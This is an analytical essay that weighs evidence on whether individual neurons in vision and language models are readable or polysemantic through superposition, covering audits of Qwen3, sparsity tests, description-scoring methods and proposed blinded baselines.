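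Researchers could also test what the small networks can still tell apart by training a simple classifier on a layer's activations. For example, one neuron might respond to every kind of car while the network still distinguishes taxis from sports cars, perhaps through the exact strength of that neuron's response or through a combination of neurons. If the classifier can't separate the two, the network has lost the distinction, which would fit Cammarata's account. If it can, researchers would have to find where the network keeps the information before concluding that the neurons' labels fully describe the layer.

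### Who judged the neurons

Most of these results depend on someone's judgment that a neuron is "easily interpretable". The summary of the essay omits who rated the last layer, what counted as easy, and whether the raters knew which network each neuron came from. Cammarata writes that this is the first substantial network he feels he mostly understands. His impression is some evidence because he is an expert, but he also has a hypothesis to defend.

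Blinding matters here because people find meaning easily. The 2017 article reported that even random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, "often seem interpretable", although less often than single neurons do. An earlier study, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites, had found neurons no more interpretable than random combinations. A score of 99 percent therefore means little unless we know how random directions in the same layer would score. It would be impressive if raters accepted 5 percent of the random directions, but if they accepted 60 percent, they would probably be too generous for the score to be strong evidence.

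Someone could run the experiment fairly easily, since Cammarata has put the retrained network online to browse. Raters would see neurons from the old and new networks mixed with random directions, without knowing which was which. They would describe each one from a set of images, and other people would use the descriptions to predict which new images excite it. This would test whether a description is accurate, as well as whether it sounds right. Tigges and colleagues later compared neurons with random directions and tested descriptions by prediction, but in language models.

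### Other evidence for superposition in InceptionV1

Some evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 is independent of *Zoom In*. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found curve detectors that are not visible in any single neuron. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) did similar work on later layers.

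Bozoukov assumes that superposition causes the mixed responses, so the readable features in that study don't independently test the cause. The extra curve detectors are more interesting because they might be real features that the network stores across several neurons. But curve detectors respond to a range of angles, so a curve that falls between two of them partly excites both. A sparse autoencoder with spare entries could give that in-between angle its own entry even if the network does nothing special with it. It would help to ask here what Cammarata asked about the car-dog circuit, which is whether any later neuron uses this particular combination or whether later neurons use the two curve detectors separately.

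Cammarata has also questioned sparse autoencoders. According to 高, he found that the features from one responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. If so, the autoencoder gave a less precise description than the neurons did in that case, though this does not show that every feature it finds is an artefact.

His results therefore considerably weaken the case for superposition in InceptionV1, although the V shape needs a proper test. They are much weaker evidence about other networks. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so an average category makes up roughly one image in a thousand. Much of what a language model stores comes up far more rarely, which makes superposition more useful there.

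## What counts as a readable neuron in a language model

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In these estimates, roughly 90 percent of its poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

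The share of poles with one main job can be higher than the share of neurons with one main job at each pole. If 10 percent of poles lack a single main job, between 80 and 90 percent of neurons have one at each pole, depending on how often the messy poles belong to the same neurons. Even these neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Cammarata can accept this because by "clean" he means that a network has a coherent organization that people can read directly, not that each neuron does only one thing.

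The unexplained 2 to 4 percent is still many poles. It would be about 18,000 to 35,000 of the 884,736 in Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the audited model. Cammarata's breakdown also gives no separate share for poles with two clear but unrelated jobs, which superposition would produce. Such poles may be rare, or they may be among those his team does not yet understand. The nearest figure he gives is the 97 percent from his closer inspections, which leaves up to 3 percent that might be arbitrary mixtures.

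### Weak activations and the Titanic neuron

A neuron's activation ranges from almost zero to its maximum, so anyone counting the things it responds to has to decide how weak an activation to include. Cammarata's example is a neuron that responds most strongly to text about the Titanic, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period.

Suppose the neuron's highest activation is 10, passages about the Titanic produce activations of 6 to 10, other voyages produce 3 to 5, and steam engines produce 1 to 2. An auditor who counts only activations above half the maximum finds one job. Lowering the cutoff to 30 percent reveals a second, related job. At 10 percent, the auditor finds three jobs, or perhaps a single broad one such as "the Titanic and its world".

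The kind of cutoff also matters. Many researchers use percentiles, which make neurons for rare subjects look worse than neurons for common ones. In a sample of a million tokens, the top 1 percent is 10,000 tokens. If only 500 of them concern the Titanic, the other 9,500 come from weaker responses and the neuron looks messy, whereas a neuron for a common word could respond strongly to all 10,000. A cutoff at a fraction of the maximum avoids this problem but depends on a single extreme value. One unusual activation of 40 would raise the halfway mark to 20 and exclude every ordinary passage about the Titanic.

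Cammarata is reluctant to apply one standard to all neurons and prefers to trust the range of activations each neuron has learned. That makes sense for someone studying a single neuron, but in an audit it lets the auditor choose whichever cutoff gives the tidier answer, unless the rule was set beforehand.

His main defence is that a lower cutoff usually adds related things and seldom makes a readable neuron unreadable. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Weak activations are the right place to look for superposition, since work on toy models found that it can be largely confined to them. If superposition is common in Qwen3-32B, many neurons should respond weakly to things unrelated to what they mainly respond to. Two examples are too few to establish how often that happens. Counting related and unrelated responses at each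 level of activation would give better evidence than the 90 percent figure.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of a large autoencoder study by the AI company Anthropic, objects that Anthropic named features after the examples that activated them most strongly. The critique suggests stating what fraction of a feature's activations falls in each range of strength. Readers should know if a label fits only a range that contains 0.4 percent of the activations.

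### Why 1.7 percent and 90 percent do not form one scale

Cammarata contrasts his audit with two results from 2023. One comes from the OpenAI project he started, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A language model then predicted the neuron's activation at each token from that explanation alone, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual activations. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7 percent).

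Capturing half the variance requires a correlation of about 0.71 between predicted and actual activations, and a description can fall well short of that even if it names the right subject. For example, a sample might contain 100 tokens, 20 of them in a passage about the Titanic. A neuron might fire on only 4 tokens in the sample, all in that passage, just before the word "boat", and always with the same strength. Given the explanation "text about the Titanic", the simulator predicts firing on all 20. The correlation is then 0.41, and the explanation captures about 17 percent of the variance. The neuron fails the 2023 test, although an auditor would probably say it has one main job.

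The 1.7 percent figure also depends on how well GPT-4 explained neurons. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that more capable models wrote explanations with higher average scores, but that even GPT-4's explanations were worse than humans'. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations. Some neurons therefore probably failed because GPT-4 described them badly.

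But the 2023 method could also be too lenient. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations by checking whether each neuron fired on all the inputs that fit its explanation and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates. Both results can hold if the scoring sample contains few near misses. "Ships" would score well as a description of the Titanic neuron in a sample that mixed passages about the Titanic with random text, because random text seldom mentions other ships.

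The other older result comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), which studied a small one-layer transformer. A human rater scored neurons on a 0-to-14 rubric. The median score was 0, so at least half of the neurons scored 0. According to Cammarata, a 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

| Source | Model | Judge | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
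| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 as explainer, a language model as simulator | Explanation captures over half the variance in activation | 1.7% of neurons |
| Anthropic | Small one-layer transformer | Human rater | Rubric from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Cammarata's team, partly with automated tools | Pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

The three results differ in every column, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not mean that neurons have become 50 times more readable, or that researchers have become 50 times better at reading them. Cammarata credits both better tools and more modern models. Someone could separate the two effects by scoring Qwen3-32B with the 2023 method and auditing GPT-2 XL with the 2026 tools. If GPT-2 XL scored 90 percent, the tools would explain most of the difference, whereas a score of 20 percent would mean that the models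 themselves had changed. OpenAI's announcement gives some reason to think the models contributed, since training networks with different activation functions improved the scores.

Auditing Anthropic's one-layer transformer again would test Cammarata's theory more severely. If his account of small networks also holds for language models, a human rater should be able to form some hypothesis about most of the transformer's neurons. The rater in the earlier audit could not, possibly because the tools were poor. If the neurons still look incoherent with the 2026 tools, one of his account's clear predictions will have failed.

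### Recursive generalization

Cammarata uses recursive generalization to explain most of the polysemanticity that remains. A neuron first learns to detect one pattern, and as training continues it also starts to respond to a related one. He calls the process recursive because the second pattern can lead to a third, which may have nothing to do with the first. The idea first appeared in what he calls a forgotten subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he worked on before he had watched neurons grow during training.

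The neuron that grew from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" expanded first by spelling and then by meaning. Someone who looked at it only at the end of training, and saw it respond to "iy" and "do it yourself" but missed "diy", which connects them, might call it polysemantic because the two have no string of letters or meaning in common.

Knowing about "diy" also helps a researcher decide what to examine next. The neuron might respond to "home improvement", which is close in meaning to "do it yourself", or to other words that contain "iy".

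### Telling it apart from superposition

Recursive generalization and superposition can both make a neuron respond to things that look unrelated, so a list of what it responds to may not be enough to tell which process was responsible. The two accounts differ on which things share a neuron, how they came to share it, and what later neurons do with its output.

On Cammarata's account, each thing a neuron responds to should be closely related to at least one of the others. Superposition works best for features that rarely appear together, and they need not have anything else in common. Under superposition, a neuron might respond to both "diy" and the names of Norwegian rivers. The pairings need not be random, though, since training could favour some combinations over others. Patterns with related meanings may also rarely appear together. A writer uses either "diy" or "do it yourself" at a given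 point in a sentence, so one neuron could serve both without confusion. Finding that related things share a neuron therefore supports Cammarata, but it counts against superposition only if unrelated things that appear together just as rarely share neurons less often.

If Cammarata is right about how these responses came to share a neuron, copies of the model saved during training should show the neuron responding first to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". Under superposition, an unrelated response could appear with nothing leading up to it, or be present from the start. These copies are probably the best evidence on this question, but researchers need to choose the neurons before looking at the copies. Otherwise they may forget the neurons that didn't develop step by step.

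Under superposition, something later in the model has to separate the features again. Recursive generalization does not require this, because a later neuron might use the response to "diy" and "do it yourself" as a single signal that the text concerns amateur repairs. Models still sometimes have to distinguish related things. For example, the next word after "do it" is likely to be "yourself", while after "diy" it might be "project". If later neurons use other signals to tell the two apart, that could be ordinary composition. A combination that recovers one pattern and cancels an unrelated one would be evidence for superposition. Cammarata looked for such a combination in the car-dog circuit and did not find one.

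Both processes could also occur in the same neuron. It might grow mostly by small steps and still pick up an unrelated feature because that feature rarely interferes with the ones already there. Some cases like this are consistent with Cammarata's account, since he claims only that the things that share a neuron are usually related, but it would count against his account if such cases were common.

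### What counts as one job

Anyone can make a neuron appear to respond to one thing by describing that thing broadly enough. "Text about ships or machines" covers everything in the Titanic example, and "text" covers every neuron in the model. A useful description must also exclude what does not activate the neuron.

Even a precise description of a neuron has to start from either its inputs or its effects, and the two can give different counts of its functions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. It has two functions if we count the subjects that activate it, but only one if we count the word it promotes. Shone and Dunlap counted what neurons contribute, and found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not independently confirm Cammarata's 90 percent,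 because their measure does not count a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts as a failure.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper on how researchers use the word "monosemantic", proposes two conditions for a unit to have a single meaning. The unit must correspond to one variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By this standard, the "John" neuron has a single meaning if the model uses it only to make "John" more likely as the next word. If later neurons also use it to distinguish text about computing from text about religion, splitting it would improve the explanation.

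The same reasoning applies to Cammarata's example of closely related idioms in two languages. There is little reason to count two jobs if later neurons treat both idioms alike. But if one idiom makes French words more likely and the other makes English words more likely, an explanation that merges them leaves out that difference. The phrase "at the chosen level of detail" leaves the level up to the researcher, but others can at least repeat the count if the researcher states it.

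Tigges and colleagues take a similar approach. They sort a neuron's activations by the circuits the neuron takes part in, and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. They also grant that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". Sorting by circuit makes the count of a neuron's jobs depend less on whether a reader sees a resemblance, although a researcher still has to decide when two circuits differ enough to count as two jobs.

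### A test of relatedness

Cammarata's argument is weakest where it relies on the word "related", because people can find a link between almost any two things. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* discusses two real associations, between water and drowning and between Boeing and door blowouts, but argues that an interpretation that stopped there would be limited.

Such links are easy to find by chance. Suppose a rater can think of 100 kinds of link, such as shared spelling, shape, period or place, and each has a 3 percent chance of fitting two things chosen at random. If the kinds are independent, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. The rater would call nearly every pair related, even if the neuron had combined the two things arbitrarily.

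*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares a problem in interpretability research to an error in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

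One way to test a description of a neuron is to check whether it predicts the neuron's activity on new text better than chance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) contains a simple version of this test. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini described the contexts that activated the neuron most. It then used only that description to try to sort 20 new passages, 10 in which the neuron was active and 10 in which it was silent. Guessing would score 0.5. A model designed to have readable neurons scored 0.866, which was 43 percent higher than an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. This implies that the ordinary model scored about 0.61.

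A score of 0.61 counts against the view that ordinary neurons are easy to describe, but it comes from a different network, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak explainer by 2026 standards. The test also favours strong activations, because its active passages were sampled in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired. An audit designed for this dispute would sample weak activations separately.

The test would also need near misses, such as passages about the Lusitania and about film premieres for the description "the Titanic". EleutherAI, a research group that develops open methods for scoring descriptions, suggests replacing a word that activates a unit with a synonym that does not, to see whether the description is precise enough to distinguish the two words. It has also asked a language model to write new text from the description alone and counted how often the text activates the unit. The test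 passages should come from more than one source, because Shone and Dunlap cite earlier evidence that a neuron's description can change with the dataset.

These methods test whether a description is accurate, but an accurate description can still be a list of unrelated things. "Responds to 'diy' and Norwegian rivers" might predict a neuron's activations perfectly. To test whether the things that share a neuron are related, researchers could ask raters to tell a true pair of text clusters from a false one. The true pair would be two clusters that activate the same pole, chosen by a fixed rule. The false pair would combine one cluster from each of two different poles in the same layer. Raters could find strained links in both pairs, so such links would not help them choose.

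If neurons combine things arbitrarily, raters should be right about half the time. Raters who guessed on 200 independent trials would get 120 or more right only about 3 times in 1,000, so even a modest real effect would be visible. The false pairs should match the true ones in how common the texts are and how similar their format is. Otherwise raters might succeed by noticing, say, that both true clusters consist of computer code. The researchers would also have to choose the activation cutoff, the sample of poles and the rule for forming clusters before seeing any results.

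Cammarata might reply that this overemphasizes scoring, since he cares more about why things share a neuron than about exactly what fraction of neurons have one job. He does not object to measurement itself. When Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, asked whether a network's cleanness could become a formal benchmark, Cammarata replied, according to 高, that this would not be hard and suggested methods such as ablation.

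His reply answers objections to the number well. A stricter cutoff might lower the figure from 90 percent to 70 percent without harming his case, provided that the extra jobs were related to the main one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim, but a lower figure would not settle the matter by itself. His reply does not answer the objection about relatedness, because a generous rater can invent a reason for things to share a neuron. If raters could not tell true pairs from false ones, recursive generalization would be in serious doubt even if 97 percent of poles had passed the audit.

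## Tests of readability published in November 2026

Goodfire published its technical results on 10 November. They concern Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model than the one in the October audit, and rely less on whether a neuron seems easy to understand. Tigges and colleagues began with three ways neurons could have proved useless as a unit of study. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups of them meant anything. A neuron might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Descriptions might also be too imprecise to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

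They turned these into three measurements: how few neurons the model needs at once, how many distinct roles each neuron has, and how well a written description predicts its behaviour. Later in the month, inneratom-ai extended the first measurement to 23 models. Shone and Dunlap studied the second in a different way, by examining what neurons add to a model's computation.

### How few neurons matter at once

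Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One more block, the shared expert, processes every token.

The experts that the router picks for a token contain 4,096 neurons per layer. For each token and in each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. They did not change the shared expert. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9 percent.

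The model predicts almost as well with most of its expert neurons switched off. If the loss was originally 2.0, for example, a 2.9 percent rise would lower the typical probability the model gives the correct next token from 13.5 percent to 12.8 percent.

Arbitrary axes would almost certainly do worse. Rotating the same 4,096 activations onto random axes would give values that follow a bell curve, and the strongest 7.8 percent would carry only about 38 percent of the total squared activation. Deleting the rest would discard most of what the layer computed. So the neurons are special axes, as expected if the activation function makes computations tend to line up with them.

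However, superposition could produce the same sparsity. If 20 features are present at a token and the layer spreads each over 16 neurons, at most 320 neurons would respond strongly, even if every one of them helped represent dozens of unrelated features at other tokens. The experiment shows that a researcher can ignore most neurons at any given token, but it gives much less evidence about how many meanings the remaining neurons have.

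The average may also obscure much worse predictions on a few tokens. In the example above, the loss rises by 0.058. If the whole increase came from 1 percent of the tokens, their loss would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330. This matters because superposition is most useful for rare features.

The damage may have been uneven. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those in which gate · x and up · x are both negative. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so these activations are usually small, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations tends to delete them. If the model needs them to reason, some weak activations are important. But Tigges and colleagues found that neurons generally have most of their influence on the rest of the model when their activations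 are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

A model needs far fewer than 320 neurons per layer for some predictions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for communities, groups of neurons that work together. A community is necessary for a prediction if ablating it substantially changes the model's probabilities for the next token. It is sufficient if ablating all other MLP neurons in the same layers leaves those probabilities roughly the same.

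In one case, six neurons plus four that are always on could replace all the MLP neurons in six layers. The median KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.053. A shift from 50/50 odds between two words to about 66/34 would give the same figure. The match is imperfect but close enough to preserve most confident predictions.

Many prompts remained unexplained. The search may have missed the right neurons, or the model may handle those prompts with computations that no small group of neurons carries out. The paper rules out neither explanation, though the second would weaken Cammarata's position.

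### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

The sparsity figures from Goodfire came from a single model. To find out whether they hold more widely, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Six of the models were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the model's neurons.

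In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many at each token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
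| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The families cover different size ranges, so their increases are not directly comparable. Across the Gemma 3 models, each doubling of the total number of neurons raised the number needed by about 80 percent on average.

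Part of the increase may come from how the test defines its limit. The test allows a model's loss to rise by 2.9 percent, which is a smaller amount for larger models because their loss is usually lower. A small model with a loss of 3.0 can get worse by 0.087, while a large one with a loss of 2.0 can get worse by only 0.058. The large model therefore has to keep enough neurons to reproduce its own predictions more exactly. Its predictions are also better to begin with, and some of the extra neurons are presumably responsible for that.

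inneratom-ai gave the study the title *LLMs are not already clean*, which suggests a direct conflict with Cammarata's essay. But the study counts how many neurons there are to read, and Cammarata's claim is about how readable each one is. All 286,000 neurons could have one job each. The count is more of a problem for his optimism about the field. Someone who spent one second on each of those neurons would need more than three days to get through a single token.

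Cammarata could reply that AI agents can look at far more neurons than a person can. He proposes running experiments "at agentic scale", with agents doing most of the reading. He could also reply that researchers seldom need to explain everything a model does at a token. Most of the 286,000 neurons may deal with things like grammar and formatting, which are irrelevant to a question such as whether the model is about to lie. The communities of a few neurons suggest that a narrow question can sometimes be answered with only a few neurons, but the many unexplained prompts make it hard to know how often.

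The follow-up study also found that Goodfire's own model is less sparse than first reported. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert's neurons switched on, roughly 500 in each layer. When these are included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 percent were enough to stay within the same loss. By this measure, the model is still sparse, and sparser than any dense Gemma 3 model.

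inneratom-ai found that neurons inside experts looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models comes from grouping the tokens.

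For example, a neuron might respond to both Norwegian rivers and knitting patterns. If the router sends only geographical text to that neuron's expert, the neuron never processes a knitting pattern, so it looks to an auditor like a clean neuron for rivers. Cammarata could fairly say that the neuron is clean within its own model, since the second response never occurs there. The finding matters more for extending Goodfire's results to dense models, which have no router to restrict the text each neuron processes. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the result may differ there.

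### How many jobs each neuron has

For their second measurement, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation in a given context and which later neurons used its output. They clustered these small circuits by similarity. Each cluster is a mode, one of the neuron's distinct roles, and they tried to describe each mode concisely.

Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their effect on the model. The rest had a few modes that the team could interpret. This supports Cammarata's picture of neurons with one main job, but "most" is a weaker claim than his 90 percent, which came from a different Qwen model and counted poles rather than neurons.

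One of the paper's examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A neuron like this is easy to mislabel. In "Boulder, Colorado", the token just before the state's name is a comma, so a neuron that helps predict "Colorado" may fire on the comma. Someone who looked only at the tokens where it fired could call it a comma neuron, and might then be puzzled that it fired on almost no other commas. Tracing the circuit would correct the mistake by showing earlier neurons for places in Colorado and later ones that make the state's name more likely.

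The tornado mode is harder to deal with because a researcher might never see it. Suppose tornadoes account for 1 percent of the neuron's strong activations. Someone who reads 100 of these at random has a 37 percent chance of finding no tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would look almost perfect, since it would be correct for the other 99 percent. But in a weather report, the tornado mode could be the only one that matters.

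It is also unclear whether the two modes are related in the way Cammarata's account requires. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", and tornadoes are common on the state's eastern plains. Either link could explain why they share a neuron, or both could be coincidences that someone noticed afterwards. If the link is spelling, the neuron might also respond weakly to "desperado" and "avocado", while if it is subject matter, the neuron might respond to hail or to Kansas. An arbitrary pairing would be more plausible if the neuron responded to none of these. Copies of the model saved during training could show whether the tornado mode grew out of the Colorado one.

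If a neuron has two modes, the rest of the model needs a way to distinguish them. Tigges and colleagues examined two circuits in which a model does this. Their work is useful evidence on whether neurons are workable units, because a researcher can follow the same cues as the model. It does not favour either superposition or ordinary composition as the explanation for the mixture, since both can involve using context to interpret an ambiguous signal.

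#### Comparison with random directions

Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions in activation space. They needed this comparison because clustering methods produce clusters from almost any data, and a language model can usually produce a label for each one. A random direction mixes many neurons, so it should take part in many unrelated circuits. If the method assigned it only one or two neat modes, finding neat modes in real neurons would be weak evidence that those neurons are readable.

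But random directions are easy for neurons to beat. A neuron that arbitrarily combined three features would still look much tidier than a random direction, which mixes hundreds of neurons. Some neurons in the toy models combined only a few features in this way. Beating random directions therefore rules out the idea, which some early studies had seemed to support, that neurons are no more readable than arbitrary directions. There could still be a moderate amount of superposition among neurons.

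A second kind of baseline would test the method itself, by running it on an untrained copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and counting the convincing modes it finds. Méloux and colleagues note that the dead-salmon problem extends even to causal analyses, which change part of a network and measure the effect. Goodfire's modes come from analyses of this general kind.

#### Neurons with many kinds of response

Some neurons in a much smaller model appear to respond to less closely related kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting neurons into subunits and illustrates it with three neurons from layer 16 of the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method split them into 24, 19 and 24 subunits respectively, and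 the subunits the researchers examined responded to more specific patterns, such as sports scores or cell biology.

These neurons count against Cammarata's expectation that neurons in small networks are coarse but coherent. "Web styling and conversational prose" does not sound like a broad version of any single category. But the three neurons were chosen to illustrate a method for mixed neurons, so they are a poor guide to how common such neurons are. The subunits also differ from Goodfire's modes, so 24 subunits do not necessarily correspond to 24 roles in the model's circuits.

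*DUNE* also reports automatic description scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 for the original neurons. The highest score was for the neuron for mathematical notation and everyday prose, which the method split into 24 subunits. Goodfire was right to test the number of a neuron's roles separately from the accuracy of its description, because a neuron can evidently score well on a description test while responding to several kinds of text.

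### Whether a description predicts the neuron's behaviour

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on each neuron and write its description. They then gave each description to another model, the judge, and tested what the judge could do with it.

In the first test, the judge had to distinguish random text from passages in which the neuron fired, and it was right 95 percent of the time. This is much better than the ordinary model's score of roughly 0.61 in *Sparse Transformer*, although some of the difference surely comes from Goodfire's agents.

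Random text, however, contains few passages that almost fit a description, so the description "American states" might do nearly as well as "Colorado" unless the judge also had to rule out passages about Utah and Wyoming. *Sparse Transformer* illustrates how specific some neurons can be. In that specially designed model, one neuron fires on the moral at the end of a story and another on loud sounds such as bangs. Passages from the middle of a story would test the first description much better than random text would.

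The usefulness of a 95 percent score also depends on which kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose the Colorado neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it does not. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would have fired in fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages. The flags would be far more reliable if the judge's mistakes were nearly all missed cases. Someone using descriptions to search a large body of text would need to know the two error rates separately.

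The second test, simulation, is more demanding. The researchers switch a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions. The judge then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers insert these predictions in place of the real activations. If the description is good, much of the damage should disappear. The score is

(loss with neuron ablated − loss with simulated activations) ÷ (loss with neuron ablated − loss at the ceiling)

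where the ceiling marks the most damage that a simulation could restore. In the range of strong activations, the simulations recovered 73 percent of it.

The 73 percent is a share of the ceiling, the most that any simulation could repair, which may be less than the full damage from ablation. If ablation caused 100 units of damage and the best simulation could repair 80, recovering 73 percent of the ceiling would mean repairing about 58 units. The test also deals with one neuron at a time, so someone who replaced thousands of neurons with simulations would have to check whether the remaining errors cancel or compound.

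Even so, simulation is probably the best of the tests, because it weighs mistakes by how much they affect the model. For the neuron that fires only before the word "boat", a simulation based on "text about the Titanic" would add the output vector at 16 tokens where the neuron does not fire, which could do more harm than leaving the neuron off. A vague description therefore scores badly, even if it names the right subject.

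In the third test, the judge reads the description and writes new text that should activate the neuron. These texts made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify a real cause of the firing, since a description based on a misleading correlation would be of little help in writing such text. But a writer can pack a passage with more references to Colorado than any natural text contains, so exceeding the sample's maximum may be easier than it sounds. The test also cannot detect omissions. Text written from the description "Colorado" could produce record activations even if the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

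### What neurons add to the model

Starting from the fact that a neuron can fire for many reasons but has only one output vector, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. On this view, a neuron always pushes in the same direction, and the context determines when and how strongly.

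This makes outputs a good place to look for superposition. If a neuron served both "diy" and Norwegian rivers as two separate features, its single output vector would have to carry both. Whenever the text mentioned one of those rivers, the neuron would also add something about home repairs, and the rest of the model would have to cancel it or work despite the noise. A list of what activates the neuron isn't enough to tell whether this is happening or whether the neuron, like the "John" neuron, makes the same useful contribution in two different contexts.

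Shone and Dunlap interpreted output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The "J" stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average Jacobians calculated at many token positions to get one fixed conversion for each layer. Applying the conversion to a neuron's output vector gives the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce.

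By this method, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. The figure should be much higher if superposition regularly packed unrelated features into neurons. This is the most direct evidence from November against widespread superposition in MLP neurons, and it came from researchers outside Goodfire.

The figure could be too low. The J-lens reveals concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that a much larger amount of automatic processing lies beneath these. A neuron's second contribution could be part of that processing and never appear as a word. The main concept could also hide a second one with a small weight, like the secondary features in the toy models.

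The J-lens is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that it gives equal weight to every token position, and that some positions have gradients noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Noise could make the 1 percent figure too high or too low, since it might add an unrelated word to a clean neuron's reading or hide a real second concept. Repeating the count with the J++ lens would help to show which effect is larger.

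Even if the 1 percent figure is accurate, it could amount to a lot of neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons at each token, so 1 percent would be nearly 3,000 if the same rate applied. That would matter little if the extra contributions were small and scattered, but more if they were concentrated in a particular kind of computation.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, in which case a researcher who understood a neuron in layer 10 would need a translation before relating it to one in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. Across most layers, an output that promotes "John" in one layer had roughly the same effect in another.

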